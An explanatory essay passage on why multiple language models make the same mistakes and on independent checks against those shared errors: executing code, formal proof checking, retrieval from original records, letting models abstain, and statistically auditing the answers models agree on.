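Some errors come from the way models process text. Kalai and colleagues asked models from three companies how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, and other models gave answers as high as 7. Models read the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, which makes its letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out before it answers, counts reliably. Models that share a limitation can therefore fail on the same question but give different wrong answers.

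Researchers disagree about how much architecture matters. *The Randomness Floor* (2026) measures how far models' word choices depart from randomness on different subjects. Three families of transformers, the standard design, had nearly identical results despite different training data, with correlations above 0.93 across subjects. Mamba2, which has a different architecture, had correlations of only 0.58 to 0.72 with them. But *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) finds that transformers and two alternative designs go through similar stages in training, perhaps because all of them learn to predict the next word. Neither paper compares the models' factual errors, and Goel and colleagues' comparison of errors included only one unusual architecture.

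Different post-training may not make models very different either. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, tried to change the metaphors that Llama-3.1-8B favours. They post-trained it on about 1,000 examples, one of which compared time to a sandwich. The model still compared time to a river in 48% of its metaphors, and it began using the sandwich metaphor only when the example appeared five to seven times. An example of a metaphor the model already favoured made that metaphor much more common. Post-training may affect factual claims differently, since Kalai and colleagues note that it reduces some common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

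The table matches each cause with checks that don't share it. The examples are plausible cases, not proven ones.

| Cause | Possible example | Evidence | Checks that escape it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaps in shared text | Wrong titles for Kalai's dissertation | Experiments with simple classifiers | Retrieval, abstention |
| Repeated falsehoods | Common misconceptions | Experiments on single models | Original records, audits |
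| Misleading associations | Rust modules mistaken for crates | Experiments on single models | Registries, running code |
| Rewards for guessing | Answers about invented concepts | Proofs and a survey of tests | Abstention |
| Other models' outputs | "react-codeshift" in copied skill files | Experiments with formatting faults | Registries, original records |
| Similar design | Miscounted letters | Comparisons of existing models | Running code |

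### Running code and checking proofs

The output of a program doesn't depend on what any language model has learned. One line of code counts the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" correctly, no matter how many models would agree on a wrong number. This kind of check takes little work when the question is a calculation.

Testing a larger program takes more effort, because somebody has to choose the inputs and work out the correct outputs. The students in Knight and Leveson's study and the coding agents in Ron and colleagues' study wrote programs that passed 200 tests but later failed together on rarer inputs. If a model writes both the program and its tests, it may build the same misunderstanding into both. People can reduce that risk by writing the expected outputs themselves from the specification, without looking at the program.

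Proof checkers are programs that test whether every step of a mathematical argument follows from the axioms and earlier steps. They can only read proofs written in a formal language. In 2020, the mathematician Peter Scholze asked for a computer check of a theorem he and Dustin Clausen had proved, because he still had some doubts about the proof. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*, a 2026 post on the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, reports that a formal version of the argument passed computer proof checkers and that Anthropic's researchers also confirmed the argument. Several language models that merely agree a proof looks sound may all have overlooked the same gap.

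A proof checker doesn't verify that the formal statement means what people think it means. If a model mistranslates the problem, the checker will accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem, and a second model may also fail to detect the mistranslation. Someone who understands the problem therefore has to read the definitions and the final statement, though not every step of the proof. Translating the argument takes effort, and most claims about history, law or medicine have no formal version to check.

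### Looking the answer up

Retrieval means searching for documents and answering from them instead of from memory. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) cites earlier findings that models answer a factual question more accurately when more training documents cover it, and that retrieval helps most with rarely mentioned facts. Checking a registry to catch invented software packages is an especially simple case of retrieval because the registry determines which packages exist.

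Retrieval is a weaker check when the search covers the same web pages the models learned from. If those pages repeat a falsehood, the search will appear to confirm it. Counting the pages doesn't help if their text was copied from one another. For example, the many GitHub repositories that named react-codeshift amounted to only about one independent source, because they all contained copies of the same batch of files. Checking the original record, such as a birth register or a court judgment, avoids this problem but takes longer, and the record may not be public.

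Retrieval can also introduce errors. Becker and colleagues showed that a misleading passage can turn a model away from the right answer. Kalai and colleagues point out that the usual scoring still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing useful. Somebody therefore has to check that the source supports the claim. Checking a long report this way can take more work than writing it.

### Letting a model decline

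One model that declines to answer can stop a group from reaching a false consensus. Leading models differ greatly in how often they decline on Artificial Analysis's test of factual recall.

| Model | Wrong answers, as a share of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

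The first figure comes from Artificial Analysis's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), and the others from *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026). Suppose the same rates hold on questions that neither model in a pair can answer correctly, and that whether one guesses doesn't depend on whether the other does. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 would both give a wrong answer on about 30% of those questions, and GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon on about 2%. Even if the second pair's guesses overlapped as much as possible, both models would be wrong on at most 4%.

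If the software that counts the votes ignores abstentions, the warning they provide is lost, and four matching answers with one abstention appear unanimous. A cautious model may also withhold answers it would have got right, leaving a person to find them some other way. Abstention helps least against misleading associations, which made Wang and colleagues' models confident in answers they had no basis for.

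### Auditing what the models agree on

People who check only the answers on which models disagree miss the errors that the models share. To measure these shared errors, they have to verify a random sample of the agreed answers without using a language model. They should also work out their own answers before seeing the models', since people can adopt a mistake that someone else states confidently.

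Suppose two models agree on 10,000 claims and an auditor checks 300 of them. If six are false, the best estimate is that 2% of the agreed claims are false, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.7% to 4.3%, or 70 to 430 false claims that passed both models. If the auditor finds none, the true rate is probably below 1%. Contradictory verdicts can reveal some shared errors without human checking, but an audit can also catch errors on which the models are consistent.

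At ten minutes per claim, checking 300 claims takes 50 hours. To show that fewer than one agreed claim in 1,000 is false, an auditor would have to check about 3,000 and find no errors, which would take 500 hours. The result holds only for the models and the kind of question in the sample, so a new model or subject requires another audit. A user can judge from an audit whether the error rate is tolerable or every claim needs an external check, but the audit doesn't correct claims outside the sample.

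Auditors need a reliable way to find the truth, which doesn't always exist. They can't verify a forecast until the event, which may come after the decision that depended on it. Some historical details survive only in accounts copied from one another. For questions of taste or moral judgement, auditors can measure whether people agree with the models, but not whether the models are right.
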